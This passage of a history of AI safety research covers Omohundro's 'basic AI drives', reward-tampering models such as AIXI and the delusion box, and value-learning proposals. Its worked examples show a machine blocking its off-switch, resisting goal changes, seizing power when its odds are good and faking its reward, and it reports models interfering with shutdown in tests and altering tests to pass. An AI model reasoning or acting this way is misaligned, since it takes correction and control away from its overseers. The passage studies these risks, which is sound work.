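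The company was working on software that could understand and improve itself. Omohundro explained why in a talk at Stanford that October, *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007). Programmers on large projects produced about nine lines of working code a day, he said, and their mistakes had destroyed a rocket and killed hospital patients. On one of his own projects, fifteen researchers and students had examined about thirty lines of code for roughly six months before anyone found a serious error. He concluded that people should not write software at all.

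Like Yudkowsky, Omohundro came to see the danger while trying to build the machine. He sat on the Singularity Institute's advisory board, but he also had a product to develop. He told the Stanford audience that the obvious design for such a product, a system that simply maximises its own performance, would be extremely dangerous.

### Why machines would come to maximise expected utility

The AI programs of the time included neural networks, theorem provers and programs that evolved by trial and error. Omohundro argued that self-improvement would gradually remove the differences between these designs, so that they would all end up behaving like the expected-utility maximisers of economics.

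Omohundro relied on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 and that others later extended. The usual version shows that anyone who obeys certain axioms of rational choice acts as if maximising expected utility. Nobody can assume that a complicated program will obey these axioms, so Omohundro restated the theorem in terms of *vulnerabilities*, situations in which a system uses up resources and gains nothing by its own standards. He argued that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as if it maximised expected utility.

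The simplest vulnerability is a circular preference. Suppose an agent would rather be in Memphis than in New York, in New York than in Chicago, and in Chicago than in Memphis. If it will pay $10 for each move to a city it prefers, it will spend $30 on a round trip back to where it began, and a travel agent who noticed this could keep selling it the same trip until its money ran out.

In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro described a bird that mistook its reflection in his car's bumper for a rival and attacked it every day for a month. Evolution corrects such errors only where they have cost animals offspring, but a machine that can inspect its own code could look for its errors before anyone exploits them.

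This part of the argument has limits. A circular preference wastes resources only if the agent faces the choices in the circle, and Omohundro accepted that a machine would remove its irrationalities only if doing so did not take too many resources. The theorem also requires only that preferences be consistent, whatever they are about. A machine whose only goal is to shut down when its operator asks is just as consistent as one whose only goal is to play chess well, and it has no vulnerability to repair. To derive the drives, Omohundro also had to assume that the machine has goals it can serve better by continuing to run.

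### A chess machine's reasons

Omohundro gave a ten-minute version of the argument on 3 March 2008, at a workshop after the first conference on artificial general intelligence, in Memphis. An earlier speaker, Ron Arkin, had ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. Omohundro replied that even a chess machine could be harmful (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009).

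Suppose a chess machine's utility is the number of games it wins. It wins six a day and could run for another 1,000 days, for an expected total of 6,000 wins. (All figures here are invented.) It calculates that if it stopped playing for ten days to rewrite its search method, it could then win seven games a day, for a total of 990 × 7 = 6,930. It therefore has a reason to improve itself. Omohundro doubted that designers could prevent this by denying the machine access to its own code, because it could build a second machine with the better design or hire someone else to do the work.

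However, a machine takes a risk when it rewrites its own code. If its goal is implicit in thousands of lines, one careless change could alter the goal without the machine noticing. The machine therefore has a reason to work out exactly what its goal is and store it explicitly as a utility function.

The machine also has a reason to keep other people from changing its utility function. If its owners made it spend half its time on checkers, it would win only 3,000 games of chess. The altered machine might be satisfied with that, but the present machine decides whether to resist the change, and it values only chess. Yudkowsky had relied on this reasoning in 2001 to keep a Friendly AI friendly. Omohundro's version applies to bad goals as well, which makes Wiener's problem worse, because a machine that starts with the wrong purpose will have a reason to stop people from correcting it.

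A chess-playing machine must keep count of its wins somewhere, and what it does with the counter depends on how its designers worded the goal. If the goal is a high number on the counter, the machine can raise the number without playing chess. Omohundro compared this to rats with wires in the pleasure centres of their brains, which pressed a lever for stimulation and refused food. If the goal is to win actual games, a false count is useless to the machine, so it has a reason to protect the counter from tampering. Omohundro thought that this wording solved the problem, but the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concluded from a survey of the literature in 2013 that it remained unsolved for self-improving machines above a certain level of ability.

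Shutdown is simpler, because a machine that is off wins nothing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the operator will switch the machine off tonight, and that the machine could block the switch by giving up one day's play. Leaving the switch alone gives an expected 0.8 × 6,000 = 4,800 wins, and blocking it gives 999 × 6 = 5,994. The machine therefore blocks the switch, although nobody programmed it to value its own survival. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro added that if the operator kept trying, the machine might decide to kill him, since nothing in its utility function counts against murder.

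The last drive is to acquire resources. Omohundro named four that all physical and computational work requires: space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can do useful work. A chess machine could benefit from more computing power, and from money for chess books and tutors, and its utility function does not distinguish between earning the money and robbing a bank. In the long run most resources are in space, so the machine might try to acquire a spaceship.

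The 2007 paper groups the drives under efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. Efficiency means moving resources to where they do the most good. If another gigabyte of memory would win a chess machine two extra games a month when used for openings but only one when used for endgames, the machine should move memory from endgames to openings until an extra gigabyte would help both equally. Creativity is the search for new ways to raise utility, and Omohundro hoped that it might lead machines towards music, love and poetry. Creativity is the least convincing of the four drives, because a machine whose only goal is to win at chess has no obvious reason to write poems.

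### How far ahead the machine looks

The result of the shutdown example depends heavily on the 1,000-day period. The table shows what happens if the machine counts only the wins in a shorter period.

| Days the machine counts | Expected wins if it leaves the switch alone | Wins if it blocks the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.4 | 12 |
| 5 | 24 | 24 |
| 30 | 144 | 174 |
| 1,000 | 4,800 | 5,994 |

Let *p* be the probability of shutdown, *T* the number of days the machine counts, and *c* the cost of blocking the switch in days of play. The machine blocks the switch if

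*p* × *T* > *c*

A machine that faces a 20% chance of shutdown, and would need a day to prevent it, does so only if it looks more than five days ahead. Self-improvement is worthwhile only if the machine looks more than 70 days ahead. A short horizon is therefore a real safeguard, but it also prevents a machine from planning the long projects for which people mostly want advanced machines.

The drives also depend on the goal having no upper limit. A machine whose goal is exactly 60 wins will finish in ten days, so it has no reason to avoid a shutdown next month. Omohundro mentioned building resource limits into a goal as one way to weaken the drive to acquire resources, though he expected some pressure to remain. That pressure might come from uncertainty about whether the goal has been met, as with Bostrom's machine that keeps recounting its million paperclips.

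The derivation also assumes that the machine's model of the world includes the switch, the operator and what happens when the operator uses the switch. Without that knowledge, a utility function over games won gives the machine no reason to block the switch. The derivation further assumes that nothing else in the utility function outweighs the gain from blocking it. If the machine lost 10,000 points for blocking the switch, it would leave the switch alone, although *Corrigibility* later showed how hard it is to choose such numbers without creating new faults.

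In Memphis, Omohundro listed three exceptions to goal protection. A machine's utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the machine for deleting the function. A machine might also discard parts of a very large function to save storage space. Carl Shulman, who had commented on the paper, suggested the third exception. A machine might adopt a desire to take revenge even at a loss to itself, and deter potential attackers by showing them this desire.

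Omohundro considered all three exceptions rare. In 2013 he added another, which seems more likely to arise in practice: a machine may accept a new goal if the alternative is worse for its present one. If the chess machine's owners let it choose between playing checkers half the time and being shut down immediately, it should accept the checkers, because 3,000 wins are better than none. People who can credibly threaten to switch a machine off may therefore be able to correct its goals.

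### Objections

Omohundro had expected people to accept the problem and start looking for solutions. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he recalled that some members of his audiences had stood up, red in the face, and screamed that economics does not describe intelligence. Others told him that he was treating machines as people, or that his argument held only for systems that had evolved, had emotions or were based on logic. This is his own account, which he gives to show how simple the argument is, though he mentions that videos of some of the lectures exist.

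Omohundro replies to all of these objections that his argument requires only a system that chooses actions for their effect on a goal, and does not depend on emotions, evolution or logic. He thought it applied equally to companies and committees. The reply is fair to the critics as he reports them, but it does not answer someone who doubts that advanced machines will have a single stable goal.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post by Responsible Intelligent Systems on a Utrecht University blog, objects on more technical grounds that a chess program's goals mean nothing outside the space of positions it searches. This is true of ordinary chess programs, which compare only chess moves and so cannot consider disabling a power switch. But the post treats Omohundro's argument as being about the kinds of AI systems that already exist, whereas he wrote about sufficiently advanced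 ones that can predict the effects of their actions on the world. He invited the misunderstanding by using chess as his example, because it was simple and sounded harmless.

*AI prediction case study 5* distinguishes the claim that a machine of ordinary design could develop the drives from the stronger claim that it very probably would. According to the case study, Omohundro's paper provides strong evidence for the weaker claim, because every step makes the machine better at its original task, but the stronger claim needs more assumptions. This assessment seems right for the 2008 paper, whose abstract says the drives will appear in advanced systems "of any design".

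Shulman (2010) examined whether the drives would lead to conflict with people. Suppose a machine can get a utility of 60 by cooperating, 100 by seizing power successfully and 0 by trying and failing. With a 50% chance of success, an attempt has an expected utility of 50, so the machine cooperates. It attempts a takeover only if its chance of success exceeds 60%. Shulman concluded that the drives are less threatening in machines that could plausibly defeat humanity but couldn't be confident of doing so. He suggested building machines whose demands people could satisfy with few resources. If cooperation gave such a machine a utility of 95, it would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeded 95%.

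By the same calculation, a machine may stop cooperating as it becomes more capable, even if its goals don't change, because its chance of success rises. Good behaviour while people are still in charge is therefore weak evidence about what it will do afterwards.

Omohundro wanted autonomous machines to value human rights and property, and he wanted laws to restrain those that did not, as laws restrain human sociopaths. He did not conclude that people should avoid building autonomous machines, and he saw no evidence that designing safe goals was extremely hard. He later proposed starting with deliberately limited systems that people could prove safe and using them to build more powerful ones. Good had hoped that a docile machine would serve the same purpose, but Omohundro required a proof of safety.

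### Turning the drives into theorems

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, both then connected with MIRI, called the earlier arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical". In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* they studied a simple mathematical model in which an agent can gain by taking resources from parts of the world it does not care about. Omohundro called it a great start. The Future of Life Institute's *From the MIRI blog* notes that the model assumes little about how a machine works inside. It adds that researchers could try to design agents that break the model's assumptions, which would avoid the dangerous behaviour even if people got the goals wrong.

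Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalised the claim that agents protect their goals and looked for conditions under which it fails. They found that an agent keeps its goals only if it foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its current utility function. An agent that judges the future by the utility function it will have then would replace "win at chess" with "do nothing", because it could always fully satisfy the new goal.

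In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result about when it is optimal to seek power, meaning to keep many options open. Suppose a machine can either switch off or stay on and end up in one of three other states. If nothing is known about its goal, each of the four states is equally likely to be the one it rates highest, so staying on is the best choice for three goals out of four. If 99 states required it to stay on, the proportion would be 99%.

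This result supports Omohundro's argument because it does not depend on chess or any other particular goal. But it treats goals as if they were drawn at random, whereas engineers select the goals they want, and it applies to agents that choose perfectly, which trained machines do not. In tests in 2025 and 2026, some language models interfered with their own shutdown or replacement in staged scenarios, though how often they did so varied greatly with the model and its instructions.

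### A conference for "general intelligence"

The meeting that published Omohundro's paper came about because Ben Goertzel wanted money to build AGI. In MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel recalled meeting Bruce Klein, a futurist whose main aim in life was human immortality. Goertzel persuaded him that AGI could solve the biological problems of extending life, and Klein set out to find investors. After struggling for a while, Klein decided that they should first raise the subject's profile, so they organised a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. Klein handled the logistics and Goertzel invited researchers he knew. About 40 people attended, according to *Artificial General Intelligence*, a history by Pei Wang, who worked on general-purpose systems at Temple University.

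In April 2007 Goertzel announced a full conference on SL4, Yudkowsky's mailing list. In his message, *ANNOUNCEMENT* (2007), he described a mainly technical meeting but welcomed anyone interested, academic or not, and hoped that it would be "an historic occasion". The conference took place at the University of Memphis from 1 to 3 March 2008, in cooperation with AAAI, according to the AGI Conference's *The First Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-08)*. The organisers accepted 49 papers, and the academic publisher IOS Press printed the proceedings. A publicity notice reposted on a blog as *Taking AI to next level* (2008) gives the attendance as 100 researchers, most with doctorates, but this is probably a forecast. The organisers limited attendance at the next conference to 150, according to a call for papers on the website of ILLC, a logic institute in Amsterdam.

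The founders of AI had wanted to build machines with general intelligence, but by 2008 most researchers worked on narrower problems, such as recognising speech or planning routes, and many regarded talk of the original goal as unscientific. Wang wrote that terms like "human-level AI" had become "less taboo" but were still far from popular. He and Goertzel stood to gain from presenting their subject as neglected, and AAAI's cooperation shows that the profession did not shun them altogether. Still, a meeting of about 100 people was tiny for a field whose main American society had held conferences for decades.

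The conference suited Omohundro because its participants already believed general AI was worth discussing. They were also the people most likely to build the machines he was warning about, and he told them that his argument applied to all the systems they had discussed that week, once they became powerful enough. His summit talk six months earlier had reached about 1,000 people and more than 40 media outlets, but it produced no refereed paper that other researchers could build on. The Memphis proceedings included one, and later AGI conferences published mathematical work on the problem he had illustrated with the chess machine's counter.

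## Mathematical models of agents that tamper with their own reward, 2008 to 2012

Omohundro's chess machine could raise the number on its counter without winning any games. Researchers now call it *reward tampering* when an agent gets a high reward by interfering with whatever produces that reward. An older name is *wireheading*, after rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. Between 2008 and 2012, a few people modeled the problem mathematically to study which agents would tamper and when.

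Most of these models started from AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in the late 1990s. Hutter's doctoral student Shane Legg explained it for a wider audience in his thesis at the University of Lugano in Switzerland.

### How AIXI chooses

AIXI is a mathematical definition that nobody can run as a program, because it would need unlimited computing power. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, described it as mainly a theoretical tool for studying the properties of superintelligent machines.

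At each step the agent chooses an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent does not know which environment it is in. It therefore considers every environment that a computer program could produce, and gives more weight to simpler ones. If the shortest program for environment ν is K(ν) bits long, the weight of that environment is 2^(−K(ν)), so each extra bit halves it. AIXI follows the plan π with the highest value of

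V(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V_ν(π)

where V_ν(π) is the total reward the plan would earn on average in environment ν, with less weight on distant rewards.

Suppose there are only two possible environments. In one, with a 3-bit program, a red button gives a reward of 0.5 and a green button gives none. In the other, with a 5-bit program, the green button gives a reward of 1 and the red one gives none. The weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which makes the first environment 80% likely and the second 20%. If the agent has a single press, the expected reward is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for red and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for green, so it presses red. If it has more presses and red gives no reward, it rules out the first environment and presses green from then on.

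Hutter proved that agents of this type eventually perform as well as possible in any class of environments where a general learner can do so. But learning may be slow. If only one of 1,024 buttons gives a reward, any learner should expect to press about 500 wrong buttons before finding it, even though ten bits are enough to identify it.

Some mistakes are also permanent. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent faces two unmarked doors and cannot go back once it has chosen. One door leads to plentiful rewards forever and the other to none, so no learner can do better than guess. This limits how much intelligence can contribute to safety, because even an ideal agent cannot learn by trial and error to avoid a mistake it can make only once.

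Legg and Hutter (2007) also used the theory to define intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, they complained that nobody really knew what intelligence was. They collected informal definitions from experts, extracted the essential features and expressed them mathematically. Legg's thesis summarises the result as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The measure is essentially the sum V(π) above, calculated for any agent.

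An agent's score is the sum of its rewards, regardless of how it obtained them, so an agent that tampers with its reward scores the same as one that earns the same total by doing what its designers intended.

### The last pages of Legg's thesis

Legg called his title deliberately provocative. He wrote that superintelligent machines were an "almost taboo" subject among researchers, who assured the public that the most intelligent computer in the world was perhaps as smart as an ant.

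In his last chapter he quoted Good's argument about the intelligence explosion and argued that nobody could completely rule out superintelligent machines in the foreseeable future. He thought even a small probability was reason to start work, because people had taken centuries to debate principles as plain as racial equality and would not quickly find good answers about superintelligence. He called the Singularity Institute perhaps the premier organisation in the area, but noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals.

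In these pages, Legg gave reasons to prepare but no method. He mentioned that Nick Hay, a doctoral student associated with the institute, was examining whether AIXI could help in studying the safety of intelligent machines. Legg hoped his own introduction would encourage others to try.

### Who controls the reward?

The equations for AIXI don't specify what the reward measures. Suppose a programmer rewards the agent by pressing a button whenever it does good work. The equations include a term for the reward but none for the work, so the agent will seize the button if it predicts that doing so would bring more reward.

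According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users could not train it to do what they wanted. Hutter had described the general problem in his 2005 book on AIXI, as the computer scientist Bill Hibbard pointed out in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012). But neither had compared different kinds of agent to see which would tamper.

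### The delusion box

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made that comparison in their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They placed an imaginary device, the *delusion box*, between the agent and the world. One part of each action affects the world, and the other is a small program that controls how the box changes what the agent observes next. At first the box passes everything on unchanged.

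The box stands for any way a real machine might alter its own inputs, such as rewiring the hardware that delivers its reward. Ring and Orseau gave a simpler example of a reward that goes wrong. If a designer rewards a robot for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, hoping it will explore, the robot soon learns to do both by turning in circles.

They compared four agents, all built like AIXI but with different utility functions:

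| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward number in its observations | Sets the reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations which indicate that it has reached its goal | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out many possible environments | Avoids constant use of it |

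The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception because the box returns only what the agent has programmed into it, so the agent can learn nothing about the outside world from the faked observations.

### A ten-step example

Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward of 1 on each step when its camera shows a clean floor, and 0 otherwise. By cleaning, it can keep the floor clean on six steps out of ten. With a delusion box, it could make every image show a clean floor. A robot without one might spend two steps taping a photograph of a clean floor over its camera.

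| What the robot does | Reward over ten steps | Steps with a floor that is really clean |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans honestly | 6 | 6 |
| Uses a delusion box from the first step | 10 | 0 |
| Tapes up a photograph, then does nothing | 8 | 0 |

A reward maximiser with a box chooses the second row, and one without a box chooses the third. As with Omohundro's shutdown switch, the result depends on how many steps ahead the machine plans. Over four steps, the photograph earns 2 and cleaning earns 2.4, so the robot cleans. The photograph earns more only if the robot plans more than five steps ahead.

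The robot may also be unsure whether a delusion box exists. Let *P* be the probability that it does. If the robot tries to use the box, it can expect a reward of at least 10*P*. If it cleans instead, it gets 6 in a world with a box and at most 10 in a world without one. It will therefore certainly try the box when

10*P* > 6*P* + 10 × (1 − *P*)

or when *P* is above about 71%. Ring and Orseau's general formula is

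*P* > 1/(2 − *r̄*)

where *r̄* is the average reward per step for honest work. If honest work pays nothing, the limit is 50%, and if it pays 0.9, the limit is 91%. Paying an agent well for honest work therefore raises the limit but does not remove the temptation unless honest work earns the maximum reward.

The formula gives the latest point at which the agent will turn to the box, because it makes the most unfavourable assumptions about tampering. It assumes that a failed attempt earns nothing and that honest work in a world without a box is perfectly rewarded. A real robot could go back to cleaning if its photograph fell off. Two wasted steps and eight steps of cleaning would earn it 4.8, so trying the photograph beats cleaning if

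8*p* + 4.8 × (1 − *p*) > 6

where *p* is the chance that the photograph works. A chance above 37.5% is enough.

The goal-seeking agent may start using the box much sooner, because its utility halves with each step of delay. If reaching the goal without the box takes ten steps and the box can produce the right observations in three, the agent uses the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 2^(3 − 10), or about 0.8%.

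### Is a tampering machine harmless?

Ring and Orseau gave a reason to think that a robot that stares at a photograph of a clean floor could be dangerous as well as useless. In most models of this kind, the agent exists outside its environment, and nothing that happens there can damage it. Ring and Orseau dropped this assumption too and put the agent's code inside the environment, where other things could change it.

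In their simplest case, the only alternative to the agent's original code is a "simpleton" program that always takes the same action and sets the reward to 0. An agent that uses the box perfectly then gets a reward of 1 for exactly as long as its code is intact, so its best plan is the same as that of an agent that aims only to survive.

This agent can also defend itself, because the reward is only part of what it observes. It can fake the reward and still watch the world for threats. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations of the world with false ones, so they cannot see danger coming. Ring and Orseau suggested that the goal-seeking agent might therefore look for a safe state before using the box, perhaps by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. Those threats would presumably include anyone who tried to restore its real observations.

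Omohundro had reached a similar conclusion about machines whose goal is to keep playing chess. Ring and Orseau's result covers a machine that no longer pursues its task, but they proved it only for a special case with one alternative program.

According to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a Singularity Institute paper, a reinforcement-learning agent of the time might tamper with its reward but be unable to become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware. This is a fair description of AIXI, but not of Ring and Orseau's second model, in which the agent observes its own code. A machine that tampers with its reward is likely to be dangerous only if it understands that damage to its hardware would end its reward.

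Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the most suitable design for AGI, in the sense that it would do what its utility function describes without deceiving itself. But that utility function gives no weight to people's interests, and an agent that values only information might carry out any experiment whose result it could not predict.

### Dewey's agent that learns what to value

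Daniel Dewey's "Learning What to Value", which appeared at the same 2011 AGI conference as Ring and Orseau's paper, proposed giving up reward as the goal. Designers who press a reward button intend the reward as a sign of what they want, but a reward maximiser pursues the reward itself. Dewey's *value learner* is uncertain which utility function is right and uses its experience as evidence. LessWrong's *Value learning* compares it to AIXI, except that the value learner weighs all possible utility functions by their probabilities.

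In simplified form, the value of an action *a* is

value(*a*) = Σ_h P(*h* | *a*) × Σ_U P(*U* | *h*) × *U*(*h*)

Here *h* is a complete history of actions and observations that might follow, and P(*U* | *h*) is the probability, given that history, that *U* is the right utility function. The first sum is over the possible histories, and the second is over the utility functions that might be right.

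Suppose a household robot is 70% sure that its owner wants a clean floor, in which case vacuuming is worth 10, and 30% sure that she wants quiet, in which case vacuuming is worth −20. Doing nothing is worth 0 either way. The robot can also ask her and then act on her answer, but asking subtracts 1 from the value of the outcome.

| Action | If she wants a clean floor (70%) | If she wants quiet (30%) | Expected value |
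|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum at once | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 9 | −1 | 6 |

The robot asks questions, although nobody programmed it to. It also has less reason to use the photograph, because its history includes its own actions and a suitable utility function can take into account that the robot taped up the photograph itself.

The robot's choice now depends on P(*U* | *h*), which the designers have to supply. Suppose they count any answer from the owner as good evidence, however the robot obtained it. The robot could then ask a leading question to which everyone answers "a clean floor". By its own calculation it would get 10 − 1 = 9 for certain, which is more than the 6 it expects from an honest question. Yudkowsky's 2001 design had the same difficulty, since somebody had to specify what the programmers' statements were evidence about, but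 Dewey's formula at least shows where that specification belongs.

*Value learners and wireheading*, a post on LessWrong, says that value learning does not permit wireheading in the traditional sense, because the agent updates its utility function by an abstract process, not a physical one. This is true of the equation, but an actual machine would store its probabilities in physical memory, which it might be able to overwrite. The equation also does not rule out the agent asking leading questions that bias what it learns. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out when some value-learning agents would have this kind of bias, and gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

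### Hibbard's machines that love people

Hibbard had been thinking about superhuman machines since he took a course on AI in 1969. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he rejected Asimov's laws because laws are ambiguous, and he feared a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to give machines emotions that would guide what they learned.

He proposed that engineers first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. He thought the machines should have no self-interested values.

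Hibbard foresaw some of the problems, including that a machine that maximised average happiness might let unhappy people die, since this raises the average. If three people score 9, 8 and 1, the average is 6, but without the third person it is 8.5. He proposed a mother's love as the model instead, because a mother values each child and attends most to the one in need. He also expected voters to support regulation that required such machines, as they support safety rules for cars and household chemicals.

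### Smiling faces the size of molecules

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter that used this proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a network that had learned to recognise smiling people would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category. If so, a superintelligence that took its values from that network might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

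Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that this machine was supposed to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face. He called these assumptions contradictory and accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason. The argument continued on several mailing lists, where Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, quoted Yudkowsky at length and replied point by point.

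Yudkowsky accepted that a superintelligence could tell human smiles from smiley faces, but asked how it would classify them. In his example, a machine learns from three human smiles marked as good and twelve other things, such as dogs, cats and boats, marked as bad. It later encounters smiley faces, which were not among the examples. "Human smiles are good" and "anything shaped like a smile is good" both fit the training data perfectly. A more intelligent machine still could not tell which rule the designers had meant, because the data do not contain that information.

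Hibbard replied that people constantly rely on a shared understanding of categories, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with that consensus would learn it. Nobody, he argued, thinks a molecular smiley is a human being. He had also dropped the hard-wiring in a 2004 paper, proposing instead machines that would keep learning to recognise people and their emotions. In his first objection to the draft, he had asked Yudkowsky to criticise these newer ideas where they had replaced the old ones. Yudkowsky offered a footnote but kept the 2001 passage, which he thought easier for outsiders to follow. He returned to the dispute in an August 2008 blog post, "Magical Categories", and quoted Hibbard's complaint about drama.

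Yudkowsky was right that a finite set of examples fits many rules, but this does not show that the machine would learn the wrong one. Adding some smiley faces to the bad examples would prevent this particular mistake. Language models can now make the distinction easily, which supports Hibbard's view that machines can learn human categories.

Yudkowsky made a stronger objection to the 2004 version, in which the machine gets its reward when people agree with its idea of happiness. He imagined tiny molecular speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" A machine may know that a speaker is not a person and still produce speakers if they trigger its reward, so better recognition does not solve this tampering problem.

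### What Hibbard thought he had got wrong

In September 2012 Hibbard published a short note admitting an error different from the one Yudkowsky had described. He wrote that the machine would maximise its reward by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy.

Suppose the machine measures people's satisfaction with their lives on a scale of 0 to 10, and a man scores 5. The machine could raise his score to 8 by finding him better work and curing his bad back. With less effort, it could raise his score to 10 by altering his brain so that he is content with anything. It recognises his satisfaction correctly in both cases, and it chooses to alter his brain.

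Hibbard described this as an instance of the general problem that Hutter and Dewey had found in reinforcement learning. He considered the argument about smiley faces moot now that he had admitted the true error. This view was a little too favorable to himself, since Yudkowsky had said for years that the proposal would fail and that the machine would produce the signal in some unintended way. Still, Hibbard published a page headed with his own mistake, which researchers rarely do.

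### Utility functions based on a model of the world

Hibbard's answer to the delusion box was "Model-based Utility Functions", which the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published in 2012. His agent works in two stages. It first uses its history of actions and observations to learn a model of the world, and then calculates utility from the state of the world in that model. In simplified form, the utility of a history *h* is

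*u*(*h*) = Σ_s P(*s* | *h*, model) × *U*(*s*)

where *s* is a possible state of the world.

The cleaning robot's model includes the camera, the photograph and the dust that gathers behind it. When the robot considers taping up the photograph, it predicts ten steps with a dirty floor and assigns this plan a utility of 0, compared with 6 for cleaning the floor. The robot also has a reason to keep its camera clear, because it cleans better when it can see.

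One objection to model-based utility functions is that the robot needs an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a note on the website of Hibbard's research centre, replies that an agent with an inaccurate model will have much simpler failures than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

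Every capable agent needs a good model, but its designers must also be able to use that model. They must identify the part that represents a clean floor, and a machine that learned its model by itself may not represent floors in any way they recognise. The part that represents "human well-being" would be much harder to find.

A model-based utility function also does not by itself fix the error Hibbard had admitted, because an accurate model will show that the man with the altered brain is satisfied. Hibbard wrote that another of his 2012 papers, "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors", superseded his earlier proposal. One possible remedy is to judge each future by the wishes people have now, before the machine has changed them. The man would presumably have refused the operation beforehand. But the machine would then also act on wishes that reflect people's present ignorance, which Yudkowsky had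 tried to avoid with *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*.

### Weather maps, agriculture and a start-up

None of these researchers began in a job meant for work on controlling AI. Legg spent four years at IDSIA, an AI institute near Lugano, on two grants from the Swiss National Science Foundation. He thanked the foundation warmly, because many funding agencies were unwilling to support such speculative research. He then became a postdoctoral researcher at University College London's Gatsby unit, which studies computational neuroscience, according to *Machine Super Intelligence*, Upcoming's notice for one of his talks. The last question on the talk's outline was whether building a superintelligent machine was a good idea.

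In 2010 Legg co-founded DeepMind, which set out to build general AI, and Google acquired it in 2014, according to Wikipedia's *Shane Legg*. He told an interviewer in 2011 that he still considered the danger serious. Like the founders of the Singularity Institute, he tried to build the kind of machine that worried him, but he had a company to do it with.

Ring worked at IDSIA too. Orseau was at AgroParisTech and INRA, French institutions for agricultural teaching and research. Dewey moved between the software industry and Oxford, where Bostrom's institute hired him in 2012.

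Hibbard was a scientist at the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Bill Hibbard*. He was the principal author of Vis5D, a leading program for animating weather in three dimensions. He could publish his 2001 proposal in *Computer Graphics* because he wrote the magazine's visualisation column, which he gave up two years later in *Goodbye* (Hibbard, 2003). He admitted in the proposal that it was not about visualisation, and explained that a talk by Ray Kurzweil at a graphics conference had been so popular that the organisers invited Kurzweil back the next day.

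### What colleagues made of it

The small AGI community received this work well. Orseau and Ring won the 2011 Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize for their paper on the delusion box and a companion paper on self-modifying agents. Legg reported that AIXI had captured the community's imagination, though he also found much confusion about it there. He said it was not widely known in academia.

When Tyler (2011) posted the abstract of Dewey's draft to a discussion group, a reader named Curt Welch asked how anyone could write an entire paper about reinforcement learning machines without mentioning reinforcement learning or citing work in the field. But he agreed with the appendix's argument that very intelligent reward maximisers would behave badly. The abstract of the published version discusses reinforcement learning by name, possibly in response to Welch's complaint.

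Hibbard (2014) later turned his papers into a free online book. The people he thanked for corrections and suggestions included Orseau, Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI and Richard Sutton, a leading researcher on reinforcement learning. Their help suggests that the work had begun to reach specialists in the methods it criticised, though they may not have agreed with it.

### What the models left out

The agents in these papers have unlimited or nearly unlimited computing time. Hibbard noted in one of his 2012 papers that AIXI is not finitely computable. A more limited machine might never work out that tampering would increase its reward, or might tamper clumsily and get caught. Ring and Orseau also assumed that their agents had already explored enough to be confident that a delusion box existed. This assumption leaves out the stage at which people could most easily notice and intervene.

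AIXI and the delusion-box agents are assumed to remember everything that has happened to them. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, dropped this assumption because a real agent's memory is part of the world and the world can change it. They found that in some environments that can change an agent's memory, only an agent that acts partly at random can perform optimally.

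The most important thing these models leave out is training. AIXI maximises future reward by definition, whereas training a neural network with rewards strengthens whatever behaviour earned them. A network trained to clean floors may keep cleaning them without ever taking the reward into account. The proofs apply to machines that choose actions by predicting their reward, so applying them to a trained machine requires showing separately that it chooses actions this way.

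Current AI systems sometimes exploit their scoring, for example when a coding model alters the tests instead of fixing the program. This resembles the robot's photograph more than the delusion box, because the model exploits a flaw in one test and does not gain control over everything it observes.

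## Raising the subject in computer science departments, 2010 to 2016

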